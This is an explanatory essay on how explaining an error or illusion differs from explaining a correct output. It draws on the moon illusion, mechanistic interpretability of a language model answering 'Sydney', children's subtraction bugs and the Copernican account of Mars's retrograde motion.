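# Explaining systematic errors and explaining correct outputs: when an explained error is an understood one

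## What is the difference between explaining a fact and explaining an illusion?

In the moon illusion, the moon looks larger near the horizon than it does high in the sky. People have known the effect since antiquity. The moon does not actually grow when it is low, since a coin at arm's length covers it equally well when it is rising and when it is overhead some hours later. There is therefore no growth to explain, but we still need to explain why the moon seems to grow.

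The coin is a rough test, because an American quarter at arm's length looks about four times as wide as the moon and would also hide a moon 50% larger. Measurement is more precise, and it shows that the disc takes up about 0.52 degrees of the visual field whether the moon is low or high, according to Oxford University Press' *Essay 6.3 The Moon Illusion*, a textbook essay on perception. NASA's *Photographing the Moon Illusion* (2025) describes how to check this by photographing the moon low and high on the same night with the same lens and comparing the horizontal diameters, which match. The atmosphere also flattens the low moon slightly from top to bottom, so the camera records a smaller disc when people see a larger one.

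Photographs also rule out the oldest explanation, that the air near the horizon magnifies the moon much as water magnifies an object beneath its surface, because a magnified image would show up in them. Aristotle, Ptolemy and many after them held this view. Ross (2019), in *The Sun/Moon Illusion in a Medieval Irish Astronomical Tract*, finds it in a fourteenth-century Gaelic treatise, whose author compared the effect to reading spectacles, and in popular science today. The physics is wrong too, since this kind of magnification occurs only when an observer looks from a thinner medium into a denser one, and an observer on the ground looks from denser air into thinner air.

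Psychological accounts have done better, though none is generally accepted. The best known owes most to Ibn al-Haytham, who wrote in the eleventh century. It holds that the visual system treats the sky at the horizon as farther away than the sky overhead. If two objects each span half a degree, the farther one must be larger, so the low moon looks larger. But the low moon, if anything, looks nearer. Defenders reply that observers are unaware of the distance estimate that sets the moon's apparent size, and then judge the moon to be near because it looks big. Ross reports that the sight of the terrain matters most in experiments, but NASA's *The Moon Illusion* points out that astronauts in orbit also see the illusion, with no terrain in front of them. Neither Ross nor NASA regards the matter as settled.

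### Accepted facts that turned out to be illusions

People commonly define explanation by contrasting it with argument. An argument gives reasons to believe something, while an explanation shows why something people already believe is so. In *Explanation and illusion*, G. Randolph Mayes (2014) accepts that explanation usually works this way but points to a large class of exceptions. He observes that many of the great insights in intellectual history came when somebody explained a widely accepted fact as an illusion.

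Mayes's first example is the moon, and his second is the backward motion of the planets. Another comes from Aristotle's physics, in which rest was the natural state of a body and continued motion required a cause. Galileo answered that whether a body is at rest or in uniform motion depends on the frame of reference, so the difference Aristotle had tried to explain was not a difference in the body itself. Mayes also cites Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, according to which the continents only appear immobile because they move too slowly for anyone to notice.

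Philosophers use the word *explanandum* for the thing an explanation tries to account for. Let p stand for "the moon is larger at the horizon". Someone who explains a fact takes p to be true and offers "p, because of c". Someone who explains an illusion offers "p is false, and it seems that p because of d". The second person still starts from an accepted fact, that the moon *seems* larger, so Mayes's cases fit the ordinary definition of explanation. But the explanandum has changed, so a psychologist looks for d in the observer, whereas an astronomer would look for c in the sky.

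A systematic error is a mistake that recurs regularly under identifiable conditions, unlike a random slip. An illusion is a systematic error in which something false appears true to the one who errs. In the moon illusion, for example, the moon looks larger whenever it is low in the sky, even to people who know from measurements that it isn't. "Systematic error" is the wider term, and it is safer to use for machines, because a program can repeatedly give the same wrong answer to the same sort of question whether or not anything appears to it.

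Finding that something is an illusion is different from explaining the illusion, though the two often happen together. Mayes holds that failing to explain a supposed fact can itself become a reason to doubt it. A reader commenting on his essay objects that this is seldom enough, and that people keep believing a supposed fact until they have a good explanation of why it seemed true. Mayes agrees, and thinks it "fairly rare" for anyone to recognize an illusion before a model exists that explains it. His own first example looks like one of the rare cases. Anyone with a camera can establish that the moon does not grow, but there is still no agreed explanation of why it seems to.

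Whether something counts as a fact or an illusion also depends on how we describe it. Mayes says that Charles Darwin explained the illusion of design in nature. One could equally say that Darwin explained a fact, the close fit between organisms and their surroundings, and removed only the belief in a designer that people had attached to it. Mayes sees a similar choice about free will, which some philosophers call an illusion and others (the compatibilists) call a real capacity that people had misconceived.

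### Explaining and explaining away

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a closely related distinction in *Explaining vs. Explaining Away*. John Keats had complained in *Lamia* (1819) that philosophy would empty the air of its spirits and the mine of its gnomes, and would "unweave a rainbow". Yudkowsky replies that the rainbow is still there. Physicists explained the rainbow, but they explained away the gnomes by accounting for the belief in them without assuming that any exist.

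Yudkowsky's test is to trace the causes of a belief and see whether they include the thing believed in. He believes he is wearing socks because light bounces off them, reaches his retina and sets off nerve impulses, from which his visual cortex builds a picture. The socks are therefore among the causes of his belief. A desert traveller who mistakes a mirage for a lake also has a belief with a full causal explanation, but that explanation includes no lake, so the belief is explained away.

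The moon illusion shows that the test requires some care. The moon is among the causes of the impression that it has grown, since the impression begins with moonlight entering the eye, but growth is not among them. The test is therefore whether the causal chain includes the particular fact believed, not just the object the belief is about.

Yudkowsky uses the distinction against an old objection to reductionism, the view that everything, including minds, comes down to the behaviour of its smallest parts. The objector says that if reductionism is right, belief in it is itself a mere result of moving molecules, and nobody needs to take it seriously. This objection depends entirely on the word "mere". The belief about the socks is also a result of moving molecules, yet it is true, and it is no accident that it is true. Finding a belief's physical cause does not show that the belief is false.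 Debunking arguments, which offer the origin of a belief as a reason to give it up, therefore need a premise about what kind of origin it was.

Explaining a belief away also does not refute it. Suppose a real lake lies a few miles beyond the mirage, in the same direction. The traveller's belief that there is water ahead is then true by luck, even though explaining the mirage has removed the reason for holding it. Showing that such a belief is false takes a separate observation, such as a survey of the desert or a measurement of the moon.

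### The parts of a language model

The same distinctions apply to the errors of language models. Suppose a model is given "The capital of Australia is" and continues with "Sydney". The capital is Canberra, so the fact to be explained is that the model ranked Sydney first, not that Sydney is the capital. Every output of a model, true or false, results from arithmetic that researchers can trace in full, so the existence of such a trace can't distinguish errors from correct answers.

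A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings, called *weights*, come from training on text. It takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. The network turns each input token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer does the same kind of calculation with its own weights.

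A layer adds its results to the vector that it receives and does not overwrite it. The running total at each token's position is the *residual stream*. If xₗ is the total on entry to layer l, then in outline

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ comes from the layer's attention heads and mₗ from its MLP. An *attention head* moves information between positions. At the word "is", for instance, a head can bring in something that the network worked out earlier at the word "Australia". Each layer has a number of heads side by side. The *MLP* (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms what is already there.

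After the last layer the network converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's *logit*. Writing z for the logits, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

so the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If "Sydney" has a logit 2 higher than "Canberra", the model gives it about 7.4 times the probability. That turns the explanandum into a number. And because the residual stream is a sum, an investigator can ask roughly how much each head and each MLP contributed to the difference.

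The individual numbers in these vectors rarely mean anything to a human reader, so researchers look for *learned features*. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) provisionally define a feature as a correspondence between some aspect of a model's internals and an outside condition that the model uses in its task. Early studies of image classifiers found single artificial neurons that seemed to respond to redness or to vertical edges. Many researchers now think that in larger networks a feature is spread over many neurons, as a direction in the space of possible activity. Williams and colleagues warn that the literature uses the word both for the thing inside the network, such as a direction, and for what that thing stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

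Researchers intervene on a network to find out which parts matter. *Ablation* means switching off a part, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average, and observing how the model's output changes. *Steering* means adding a vector to the network's internal activity, or subtracting one, to push the output in a chosen direction. *Localization* means finding which parts of the network carry a given decision. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar task as the first of two phases in interpretability research. In this phase, researchers search for a circuit, which is a minimal part of the network's computation that is responsible for a specific behaviour.

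These interventions support weaker conclusions than they may seem to. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate causal relevance from causal role. If ablating a head turns "Sydney" into "Canberra", the head was relevant to the error. But the result doesn't show whether the head fetched the wrong city, suppressed the right one or did something more general on which both depend. The size of the effect also doesn't directly measure the head's contribution, because later components can partly make up for the loss, by amounts that vary between inputs.

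Neuroscientists encountered this problem first. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region stopped the birds' song at once, while permanent damage to the region disrupted it only for a while. The sudden silencing had upset circuits downstream, so the immediate effect was weaker evidence about the region's own function than it seemed. Hu and colleagues propose stating in advance what operation a part is supposed to perform, and predicting which quantities inside the network should change under an intervention and which should not.

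### What makes an explanation mechanistic

A mechanistic explanation accounts for an output by describing the internal parts and steps that cause it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the term more strictly, with four requirements, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

The explanation must be about the model. A chatbot is a model plus software that selects tokens and perhaps runs searches or calls other programs. If that software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, "Sydney" may appear on the screen even though the model gave "Canberra" the highest probability. That mistake comes at least partly from the software, so an explanation of the model alone would not cover it.

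The explanation must also refer to real parts, a requirement philosophers call *ontic*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation puts the causes in the right order, but it fails because the aether doesn't exist. This requirement is the hardest of the four to check for neural networks because nobody observes features directly. Researchers posit them to explain what they observe, as physicists once posited subatomic particles.

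The explanation must be causal, with no gaps between cause and effect. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" cites a law but leaves out the steps, which are that the rod's atoms vibrated more strongly and this increased the average distance between them. A correlation does not qualify either. For example, the model might answer "Sydney" because that name often appears near "Australia" in print. This may well be right, but it is a causal explanation in this sense only once someone shows how the pattern produces the higher logit.

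Last, the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would count against it. If an investigator claims that a head carries the information that the question is about Australia, then replacing that head's activity with its activity from a question about Canada should change the answer predictably. If the answer doesn't change, that is evidence against the claim, but further tests may be needed because other parts of the model may have compensated.

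Meeting the four requirements takes more than successful prediction. If the model named the largest city whenever it got a capital wrong, the rule "it names the largest city" would predict every one of its wrong capitals, but the network might still contain nothing that compares cities by size. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own. None of the requirements depends on whether the output is true.

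They also leave open who is supposed to understand. The question here is whether the investigator understands, which is separate from whether the model understands anything about Australia. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it, and how detailed the explanation must be depends on what they want it for. A rough account may be enough to steer a model but far too rough to guarantee its behaviour. "Grasp" needs a definition if it is to mean more than a feeling of satisfaction. A workable one is that a person grasps an explanation when they know how the phenomenon depends on its causes well enough to say what would happen if those causes were different.

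By that standard, the coin test gives very little understanding of the moon illusion. Someone who knows only that the moon stays the same size cannot predict how it will look through a paper tube. NASA notes that it appears to shrink to about its usual size. Someone who thinks the surrounding landscape causes the illusion will predict this correctly, but will also predict, wrongly, that astronauts don't see the illusion.

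## Does an error need a different kind of explanation from a correct output?

A statement of the form "p because c" can be true only if p is true. Philosophers call this requirement *factivity*. For example, no one can explain why Sydney is the capital of Australia, because the capital is Canberra.

Explanations of errors meet this requirement, because how the moon looks and what a model ranks first are facts too. One could conclude that explaining an error is the same as explaining anything else.

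This argument is right about the form of explanations, but their content differs. A true belief is usually connected to the fact that makes it true. For example, people believe that the moon wanes in the second half of each lunar month because they watch the bright part shrink, so an astronomer who explains the waning has already explained part of the belief. An illusion can't be partly explained this way, because there is no corresponding fact.

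Explaining why a model gives an answer is different from explaining why that answer is wrong. Suppose a model says that Australia's capital is Sydney. If the Australian parliament moved the capital there, the answer would become right without any change inside the model. A complete description of the model's internal workings would explain why it says Sydney, but we also need to know that the capital is Canberra to explain why the answer is an error.

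None of this shows that errors have a different kind of cause from correct answers. Some philosophers have argued that they do.

### Reasons for correct beliefs, causes for errors

If a pupil says that 7 × 8 is 56, we explain her answer by saying that she worked it out or learned her tables, but if she says 54, we ask whether she was tired or distracted. The philosopher Larry Laudan's "arationality assumption" makes a similar distinction a rule for the history of science, reserving sociological explanations for beliefs that scientists did not hold on rational grounds. *Truth, rationality and the sociology of science* (1984) presents this assumption as the essence of a family of positions, some of which divide beliefs by truth instead of rationality.

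The distinction between rational and irrational beliefs does not match the distinction between true and false ones. A doctor who trusts a laboratory report with a swapped label has good reasons for a false diagnosis, and a gambler who follows a hunch may be right by luck. Under Laudan's rule, the doctor's error gets a rational explanation and the gambler's success does not. The rule therefore separates errors from correct beliefs only if errors are usually irrational, which needs a separate argument.

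In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) connected errors with a change in the method of explanation. He described three ways a chess player could try to predict the moves of a computer opponent. From the *physical stance*, she would work out the machine's physical state and apply the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, she would read the program and assume that every part does its job. From the *intentional stance*, she would treat the machine as if it had beliefs and goals, find the best move and expect the computer to make it. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated to predict in practice except from the intentional stance.

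A player can predict a chess computer's move by working out the best move, but only while the computer plays well. If a weakness in the program makes the computer blunder, the prediction fails, and the player has to study the program to see why. If a circuit has failed, studying the program won't help either, because a prediction from the program assumes that the circuits work. Dennett held that only the physical stance lets anyone predict a malfunction, and one of his examples is a computer full of flood water.

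Dennett allows that an observer can explain some mistakes without abandoning the intentional stance. False information can lead a rational player to make bad moves, and he counts misinformation among the things an observer may ascribe to a machine. When people behave unexpectedly, he says, we first suppose that they didn't hear or know something, and only later doubt their rationality. We could likewise say that a model answers "Sydney" because its training gave it false information, and predict that it will put the Australian parliament in Sydney too. If it puts the parliament in Canberra, the prediction fails, and we have a reason to look at how the network works.

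The physical stance can also explain correct outputs. *Making the “stance” explicit*, an online essay, illustrates it by explaining a neural network's output through the combinations of neurons that fired, and an investigator can give such an explanation for the correct answer "Canberra" as well as for the wrong answer "Sydney". The asymmetry that Dennett found is in the effort required. Anyone who can do arithmetic can predict a working calculator's answers without opening it, but has to know something about the calculator to predict its mistakes. However, someone who predicts the right answers from arithmetic alone learns nothing about how the calculator gets them.

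### Bloor's symmetry principle

The sociologist David Bloor rejected the practice of explaining true beliefs by reasons and false ones by causes. In 1976 he set out the *strong programme*, under which sociologists of knowledge should look for the causes of all scientific beliefs, whether true or false, rational or irrational. His *symmetry principle* is that the same types of cause should explain beliefs on both sides of these distinctions, though the particular causes can differ from one belief to another.

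The symmetry principle allows historians to explain beliefs by evidence. A historian can explain Galileo's belief that the moon has mountains by the shadows he saw through his telescope, as long as the historian is equally ready to explain his opponents' belief in a smooth moon by the evidence they had, such as the smooth edge of the moon's disc. The mountains could have helped cause Galileo's belief, because they cast the shadows he saw, so the truth of a belief can help to explain it. People sometimes take the principle to rule this out because they confuse the mountains with the verdict of later astronomers, which can't have caused anyone's belief because neither side could consult it.

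Bloor himself gave social causes a large role. Laudan reports that Bloor and the philosopher Mary Hesse started from underdetermination, the idea that the available evidence always fits more than one theory. If evidence can't settle which theory a scientist chooses, they argued, social factors must help settle it. But underdetermination doesn't show which other factors affect the choice. *Bloor's bluff* (1991) points out that cognitive scientists also study the causes of beliefs, so psychological factors are another candidate.

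The main objection to the symmetry principle is that reasoning is itself a distinctive type of cause. Laudan described an account on which a belief is rational if the person can give reasons for it and show that those reasons came before the belief. Such a belief has a different origin from one adopted out of loyalty or fear, so it seems odd to insist in advance that both have the same types of cause. A defender of Bloor can correctly answer that reasoning and loyalty are both psychological causes with a social background, but if types of cause are this broad, the principle excludes very little.

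*Truth, rationality and the sociology of science* sides with Bloor insofar as it argues that Laudan's case for the arationality assumption is unsound and that the assumption has absurd consequences. Even if Laudan is right that rational and irrational beliefs need different kinds of explanation, it doesn't follow that true and false beliefs do, because careful reasoning can lead to either.

### One rule, right and wrong answers

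School arithmetic is a cleaner test than the history of science, because nobody disputes which answers are correct and a pupil's rule is often simple enough to write down. Suppose a pupil subtracts column by column and always takes the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. For 298 − 113 she writes 185, which is right. For 253 − 118 she writes 145, but the correct answer is 135. In the units column she took 3 from 8 instead of borrowing a ten and taking 8 from 13.

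Her rule explains both answers, and it also predicts the size of her mistakes. Let tᵢ be the top digit and bᵢ the bottom digit in column i, counting from zero at the units. Then

correct answer = Σᵢ (tᵢ − bᵢ) × 10ⁱ

pupil's answer = Σᵢ |tᵢ − bᵢ| × 10ⁱ

where the vertical bars mean that she ignores the minus sign. The two sums agree whenever no bottom digit is larger than the one above it. Each column that breaks this condition makes her answer too large by 2(bᵢ − tᵢ) × 10ⁱ. For 253 − 118 that is 2 × 5, or 10. Ben-Zeev, who calls this the "smaller-from-larger" bug, gives the example 63 − 29 = 46. The correct answer is 34, and the formula gives the difference of 12.

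A classmate who borrows correctly will also write 185 for 298 − 113. The two pupils therefore have the same right answer with different explanations, while the first pupil's right and wrong answers have the same explanation. Sorting the answers into correct and incorrect would put the explanations in the wrong groups. (There is some evidence of a similar overlap in language models, where the same layers can write both right and wrong answers.)

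Right answers can also hide a faulty rule for a long time. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, 55 have a top digit at least as large as the bottom one, and for those the smaller-from-larger rule gives the right answer. A pupil who follows it would get full marks on a test without borrowing. Anyone would notice some other errors much sooner. For example, a page for teachers from Stanford University describes a program that adds a number where it should subtract it, which gives the right result only if the number is zero.

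### Brown and Burton's catalogue of bugs

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published the best-known study of such rules in 1978. They borrowed the programmer's word *bug* for a precisely defined faulty variant of a procedure. VanLehn's *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* describes their main finding as a surprisingly large variety of small, local misconceptions that cause systematic errors. By 1981 researchers had listed 110 elementary bugs in subtraction alone, and these can combine into many more.

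In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (1977), Brown, Burton and colleagues broke the correct procedure into its component skills and represented a pupil's misconception as a small change to that model. One boy's teacher, who had taught him for much of the school year, thought his mistakes were random, and at first the researchers did too. Then they noticed that his answers contained many ones. When a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other.

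In one word problem, a pupil had to work out how far a family would have travelled after 2,975 miles and another 1,828. He answered 3,191, but the total is 4,803. Without carrying, the columns come to 13, 9, 17 and 3 from right to left, and he wrote only the first digit of each: 1, 9, 1 and 3. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well as addition, although he had set up the sum correctly. He made the same mistake in multiplication, writing down the 4 of 48 for 8 × 6. Brown and colleagues concluded that pupils are good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

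In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) explicitly treated a bug as a prediction of which problems a pupil will get wrong and which digits she will write. They accepted that a bug existed only if it generated the answers to a whole test. By then, they and their colleagues had analysed several thousand pupils' tests with two programs, BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY, and were finding few new bugs.

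They also thought that a bug was only half of an explanation, because someone still has to explain the bug itself and why pupils have these bugs and not others. They proposed that a pupil with a gap in her procedure reaches a step she can't carry out and improvises a repair. In 305 − 108, for example, where the correct answer is 197, she needs to borrow from the tens column, which has a zero. If she leaves the zero alone and carries on as though she had borrowed, she gets 207. If she borrows from the hundreds column instead and still treats the units as 15, she gets 107. The theory has to produce the bugs that pupils have without producing ones so absurd that experienced diagnosticians would never expect to see them.

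Brown and VanLehn produced the gaps by deleting parts of the correct procedure, but they warned that this was a formal device and that the pupil may never have known the missing part. VanLehn (1985) argued in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples* that pupils learn arithmetic mainly by generalizing from examples rather than by being told. If so, the smaller-from-larger rule may come from a pupil's first examples. When none of them require borrowing, they fit both "larger minus smaller" and "top minus bottom". She may generalize to either, so the same way of learning can produce the right rule or the wrong one.

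This supports the symmetry principle for systematic errors, but many errors have not been explained this way. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, reported that computer programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed with about half of the children. *Errors in Children's Subtraction* applied a simpler set of if-then rules to more than 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds and accounted for about two-thirds of the errors, excluding misremembered number facts. Lopes, Oliveira and Judge found that the most common type of error in the work of 697 Portuguese pupils was miscalculation, which they coded separately from failures to regroup (borrow or carry).

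A slip fits the asymmetric view better. Suppose a pupil who borrows correctly writes 136 for 253 − 118 because she thinks for a moment that 13 − 8 is 6. Her procedure explains her other answers but not this one, so we have to look for something that interfered. Dennett's account also fits her case, since we can predict her answers by doing the subtraction ourselves until something goes wrong. It fits the smaller-from-larger pupil less well. Nothing has broken down in that pupil's case, and Brown and VanLehn describe bugs as intentional actions that reflect mistaken beliefs about the skill.

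### The standard of correctness

The smaller-from-larger rule finds the difference between the digits in each column. If the task were to find those differences, 145 would be the right answer for 253 and 118. The pupil's answer is wrong because the teacher asked for subtraction. An output's *standard of correctness* is what we compare it with when we call it right or wrong, and we can't get that standard from any description of the pupil's rule.

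Programmers face the same issue. In *Classifying Bugs is a Tricky Business*, Johnson, Draper and Soloway (1983) argued that classifying a program's bugs requires attention to what the programmer was trying to do. For example, a loop that stops after nine items is faulty if the programmer wanted ten, but not if she wanted nine. Dennett mentions a machine designed to fail after a certain time. Its failure is then part of its proper functioning, at least by its makers' standard, though a customer might disagree.

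A language model's output can be an error by one standard and correct by another. "Sydney" is false as a statement about the capital of Australia, but it may match the training data, if the text there contained the same mistake, and it may be what the user wants, if she is writing a quiz and has asked for a tempting wrong option. An investigator who sets out to explain "the model's error" therefore has to say which standard the model failed to meet.

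Calling an answer correct also requires a standard, but the standard is easier to overlook because the answer agrees with it. When the two disagree, the standard gives a second answer, and we want to know why the pupil or the machine didn't give that one.

### Why this answer and not the right one?

"Why did she write 145?" usually means "Why did she write 145 rather than 135?" Philosophers call this a *contrastive* question and the alternative its *foil*. To answer it, we need a cause that made the difference between the two, so a different foil may call for a different cause. She wrote 145 rather than 135 because she didn't borrow. She wrote 145 rather than 371 because she saw the minus sign and didn't add. Both statements are true, but only the failure to borrow explains the error.

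We can ask contrastive questions about correct answers too, such as why the same pupil was right about 298 − 113 when she was wrong about 253 − 118. She was right because no bottom digit in 298 − 113 is larger than the digit above it. Errors are special because the standard of correctness determines the foil, whereas we have to choose a foil for a correct answer.

The choice of foil affects what an investigator finds inside a language model. Suppose that one attention head adds 3 to the logit of every Australian city, and one MLP adds 2 to the logit of every large city, including Sydney but not Canberra. Someone who measures only the logit of "Sydney" will find that the head contributes more than the MLP. The head helps to explain why the model preferred "Sydney" to "Paris", but it raises "Sydney" and "Canberra" equally. If no other part of the model compensated, switching off the head would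 not change the lead of "Sydney" over "Canberra", while switching off the MLP would reduce it by 2.

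## What must an explanation of an illusion contain to give understanding?

An explanation of an error must do more than identify what made the difference between the wrong answer and the right one. The backward motion of Mars shows what else is needed, because astronomers explained it first as a real motion and then as an illusion.

On most nights Mars moves slightly eastward against the stars. About every 26 months it slows down, stops and drifts westward for about ten weeks before moving eastward again. Astronomers call the westward drift *retrograde motion*. Apollonius and later Ptolemy, in the second century, thought that Mars really reversed direction. In their theory Mars moves around a small circle, the *epicycle*, while the centre of that circle moves around Earth on a larger one. When Mars is on the inner side of the epicycle, it moves backward faster than the epicycle's centre moves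 forward, so the planet moves westward.

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published a system in which Earth is a planet that circles the sun. Earth is nearer the sun than Mars and moves faster, so it regularly overtakes Mars. As it does, Mars appears to move backward against the stars, much as a slower car appears to move backward against distant hills when we pass it.

### The arithmetic of overtaking

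Suppose that both orbits are circles in the same plane. Earth travels at 29.8 km/s and Mars at 24.1 km/s. When Earth passes between Mars and the sun, the two planets are about 78 million km apart and moving in the same direction. Earth gains 5.7 km every second, or about 492,000 km a day, so the line of sight from Earth to Mars turns backward by

492,000 / 78,000,000 ≈ 0.0063 radians ≈ 0.36 degrees a day

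This is about two-thirds of the width of the moon. Earth takes 365.25 days to go around the sun and Mars takes 687, so Earth gains a full lap every

1 / (1/365.25 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days

The same geometry tells us how long the backward drift lasts. Mars seems to stand still when the line of sight stops turning. If r₁ and r₂ are the radii of the two orbits, ω₁ and ω₂ are the planets' angular speeds, and φ is the angle between the planets as seen from the sun, this happens when

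cos φ = (r₁²ω₁ + r₂²ω₂) / (r₁r₂(ω₁ + ω₂))

For Earth and Mars, φ is about 16.8 degrees. The angle between the planets changes by 0.46 degrees a day, so the drift lasts about 73 days, and in that time Mars moves back by about 16 degrees. Because the real orbits are ellipses, the fastest drift varies between roughly 0.25 and 0.4 degrees a day from one pass to the next.

### Two theories with the same predictions

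An epicycle of the right size gives exactly the same figures. Let E be the arrow from the sun to Earth and M the arrow from the sun to Mars. We see Mars in the direction of M − E. In Copernicus's theory, M traces the orbit of Mars, and we subtract E because we are watching from a moving planet. But we can also start at Earth, follow M to a point in empty space, and follow −E from there to Mars. M turns once in 687 days and −E once a year, so the point moves around Earth in a large circle while Mars moves around the point in a small one, the epicycle. In this simplified form, the two theories put Mars in the same direction every night.

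Ptolemy's and Copernicus's explanations of the planets' backward motion differ in how much an astronomer has to assume. Mars drifts backward only around the time it is opposite the sun in the sky. Ptolemy had to set the timing of Mars's epicycle to match the sun, and do the same separately for Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicus did not have to assume this match, because Earth overtakes each of these planets when it passes between that planet and the sun.

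Someone who only wants to predict where Mars will be can use either theory. The theologian Andreas Osiander recommended this attitude in an unsigned foreword to Copernicus's *De Revolutionibus* (*On the Revolutions*), writing that an astronomer's hypotheses need not be true, or even probable, as long as they give calculations that fit the observations. But a reader who accepts this cannot tell whether the backward motion is an illusion, since the calculations are the same either way.

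In *Explanation and illusion*, Mayes requires an explanation to do more than fit the observations. He holds that the great discoveries of illusions are exemplary because the discoverers developed a model that explains both the illusion and the real phenomenon underneath it. Copernicus did this, since the orbits of Earth and Mars account for both Mars's usual eastward motion and its occasional westward drift.

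Wegener met only half of Mayes's requirement. He could explain why the continents seem fixed, but he had no mechanism that would move them, and Mayes finds it understandable that other scientists ridiculed him. Geologists mostly vindicated him after his death, when they accepted plate tectonics. Wegener was therefore right that the continents' apparent fixity was an illusion, although he didn't understand why they move. Mayes's requirement is better read as a condition for understanding an illusion than for being right about one.

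### What philosophers require of understanding

We can easily feel that we understand an illusion when we don't, because "it only looks that way" can sound like a complete answer. The philosopher Henk de Regt distinguishes the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, and argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) credits this distinction with reviving the subject among philosophers of science, many of whom had dismissed understanding as a mere feeling. It also cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets off the ground or how a bicycle's pedals drive it forward, but are badly wrong.

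Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding why something happens is knowing a correct explanation of it. Petkov (2021), in *The Degrees of Understanding and the Inferential Component of Understanding*, quotes his standard for comparing two people. Other things being equal, one of them understands a fact better if she grasps more of its correct explanations and the relations between them, or if her grasp is closer to scientific knowledge. For example, two students may both know that Mars's retrograde motion appears when Earth overtakes Mars, but only one may know that planets nearer the sun move faster because the sun's gravity is stronger there. She understands the retrograde motion better because she can also explain why Earth overtakes Mars.

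Other philosophers doubt that knowing a correct explanation is enough. Bradford Skow describes a person who knows that litmus paper turned red because someone dipped it in acid, but has no idea how acid turns it red. He says this person doesn't understand the change. Stephen Grimm replies that such a strict standard would rule out most everyday understanding. People can understand that their eyes are watering because they are chopping onions without knowing any chemistry. Others hold that people in these cases have some understanding, though perhaps not much. That seems right for illusions too. Someone who has heard only that Mars appears to reverse "because Earth moves" knows something true and relevant, but she couldn't say why Mars doesn't appear to move backward all the time.

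Michael Strevens also argues, in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), that a person needs more than a correct explanation to understand something. The person must *grasp* the explanation, and Strevens takes grasping a property to be roughly the ability to recognize instances of it. By this standard, a student who can recite that Earth overtakes Mars, but can't pick out the overtaking in a diagram of the two orbits, has not grasped the explanation.

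Grimm's own account concerns what a person can do with an explanation. He compares what she grasps to a map of variables that depend on one another, and says she must be able to anticipate whether and how changing one variable would change the others. This is close to James Woodward's theory of explanation, in which a cause explains an effect by making a difference to it. De Regt likewise looks for the ability to apply an explanation to new cases.

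Jupiter is such a case. It moves at 13.1 km/s and is about 629 million km away when Earth passes it. Someone who understands why Mars appears to reverse can work out that Jupiter should drift backward more slowly than Mars, at about 0.13 degrees a day, but more often, about every 399 days. Khalifa accepts that understanding involves abilities, but he sees nothing special about them, since scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another. He and Grimm disagree about the psychology of understanding, but on either view a student who couldn't work out Jupiter's motion would understand Mars's apparent reversal less well than one who could.

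The calculation for Mars falsely assumed circular orbits. Some philosophers, including Catherine Elgin, conclude from cases like this that understanding does not require truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens thinks that such simplifications help because they single out the factors that make a difference. The shape of the orbits makes no difference to whether Mars appears to reverse, so we can ignore it when explaining the reversal. But we need the elliptical shape to explain why Mars drifts faster in some years than in others. How accurate an explanation has to be therefore depends on which fact we want to explain.

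### Four questions about an explained error

Together, these accounts suggest four questions to ask when someone claims to have explained an error:

1. What is really the case?
2. How does the appearance arise from it?
3. When does the error occur, and how large is it?
4. What would remove it?

Mayes and Khalifa require an explanation to include the true state of affairs, and Skow's litmus paper example shows why it should also include how that state of affairs leads to the appearance. Asking when the error occurs, how large it is and what would remove it tests for the abilities that De Regt, Grimm and Woodward have in mind. None of these philosophers proposed this list of questions, and they would disagree about how many a person must answer to count as understanding anything.

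Copernicus's theory lets an astronomer answer all four questions for Mars. The planet always moves forward around the sun. It appears to reverse because our line of sight to it turns backward while Earth overtakes it. The apparent reversal happens about every 780 days, at about 0.36 degrees a day, and an observer on the sun would never see it. A follower of Ptolemy could match the dates and speeds but would be wrong about what Mars is doing.

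People have recognized the moon illusion without explaining it, and Mayes expects no accepted explanation until we know which of several illusions about relative size and distance is at work in the brain. Looking at the moon through a paper tube removes the illusion, and someone can discover this by trial and error, so knowing how to remove an error doesn't require understanding it.

### A preference for slow motion

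Psychologists have got further with some illusions of movement. A faint striped pattern looks slower than a bold one moving at the same speed, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. Contrast can also affect the direction people see. A thin, slanted rhombus moving horizontally across a screen seems to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat rhombus seems to move horizontally at either contrast.

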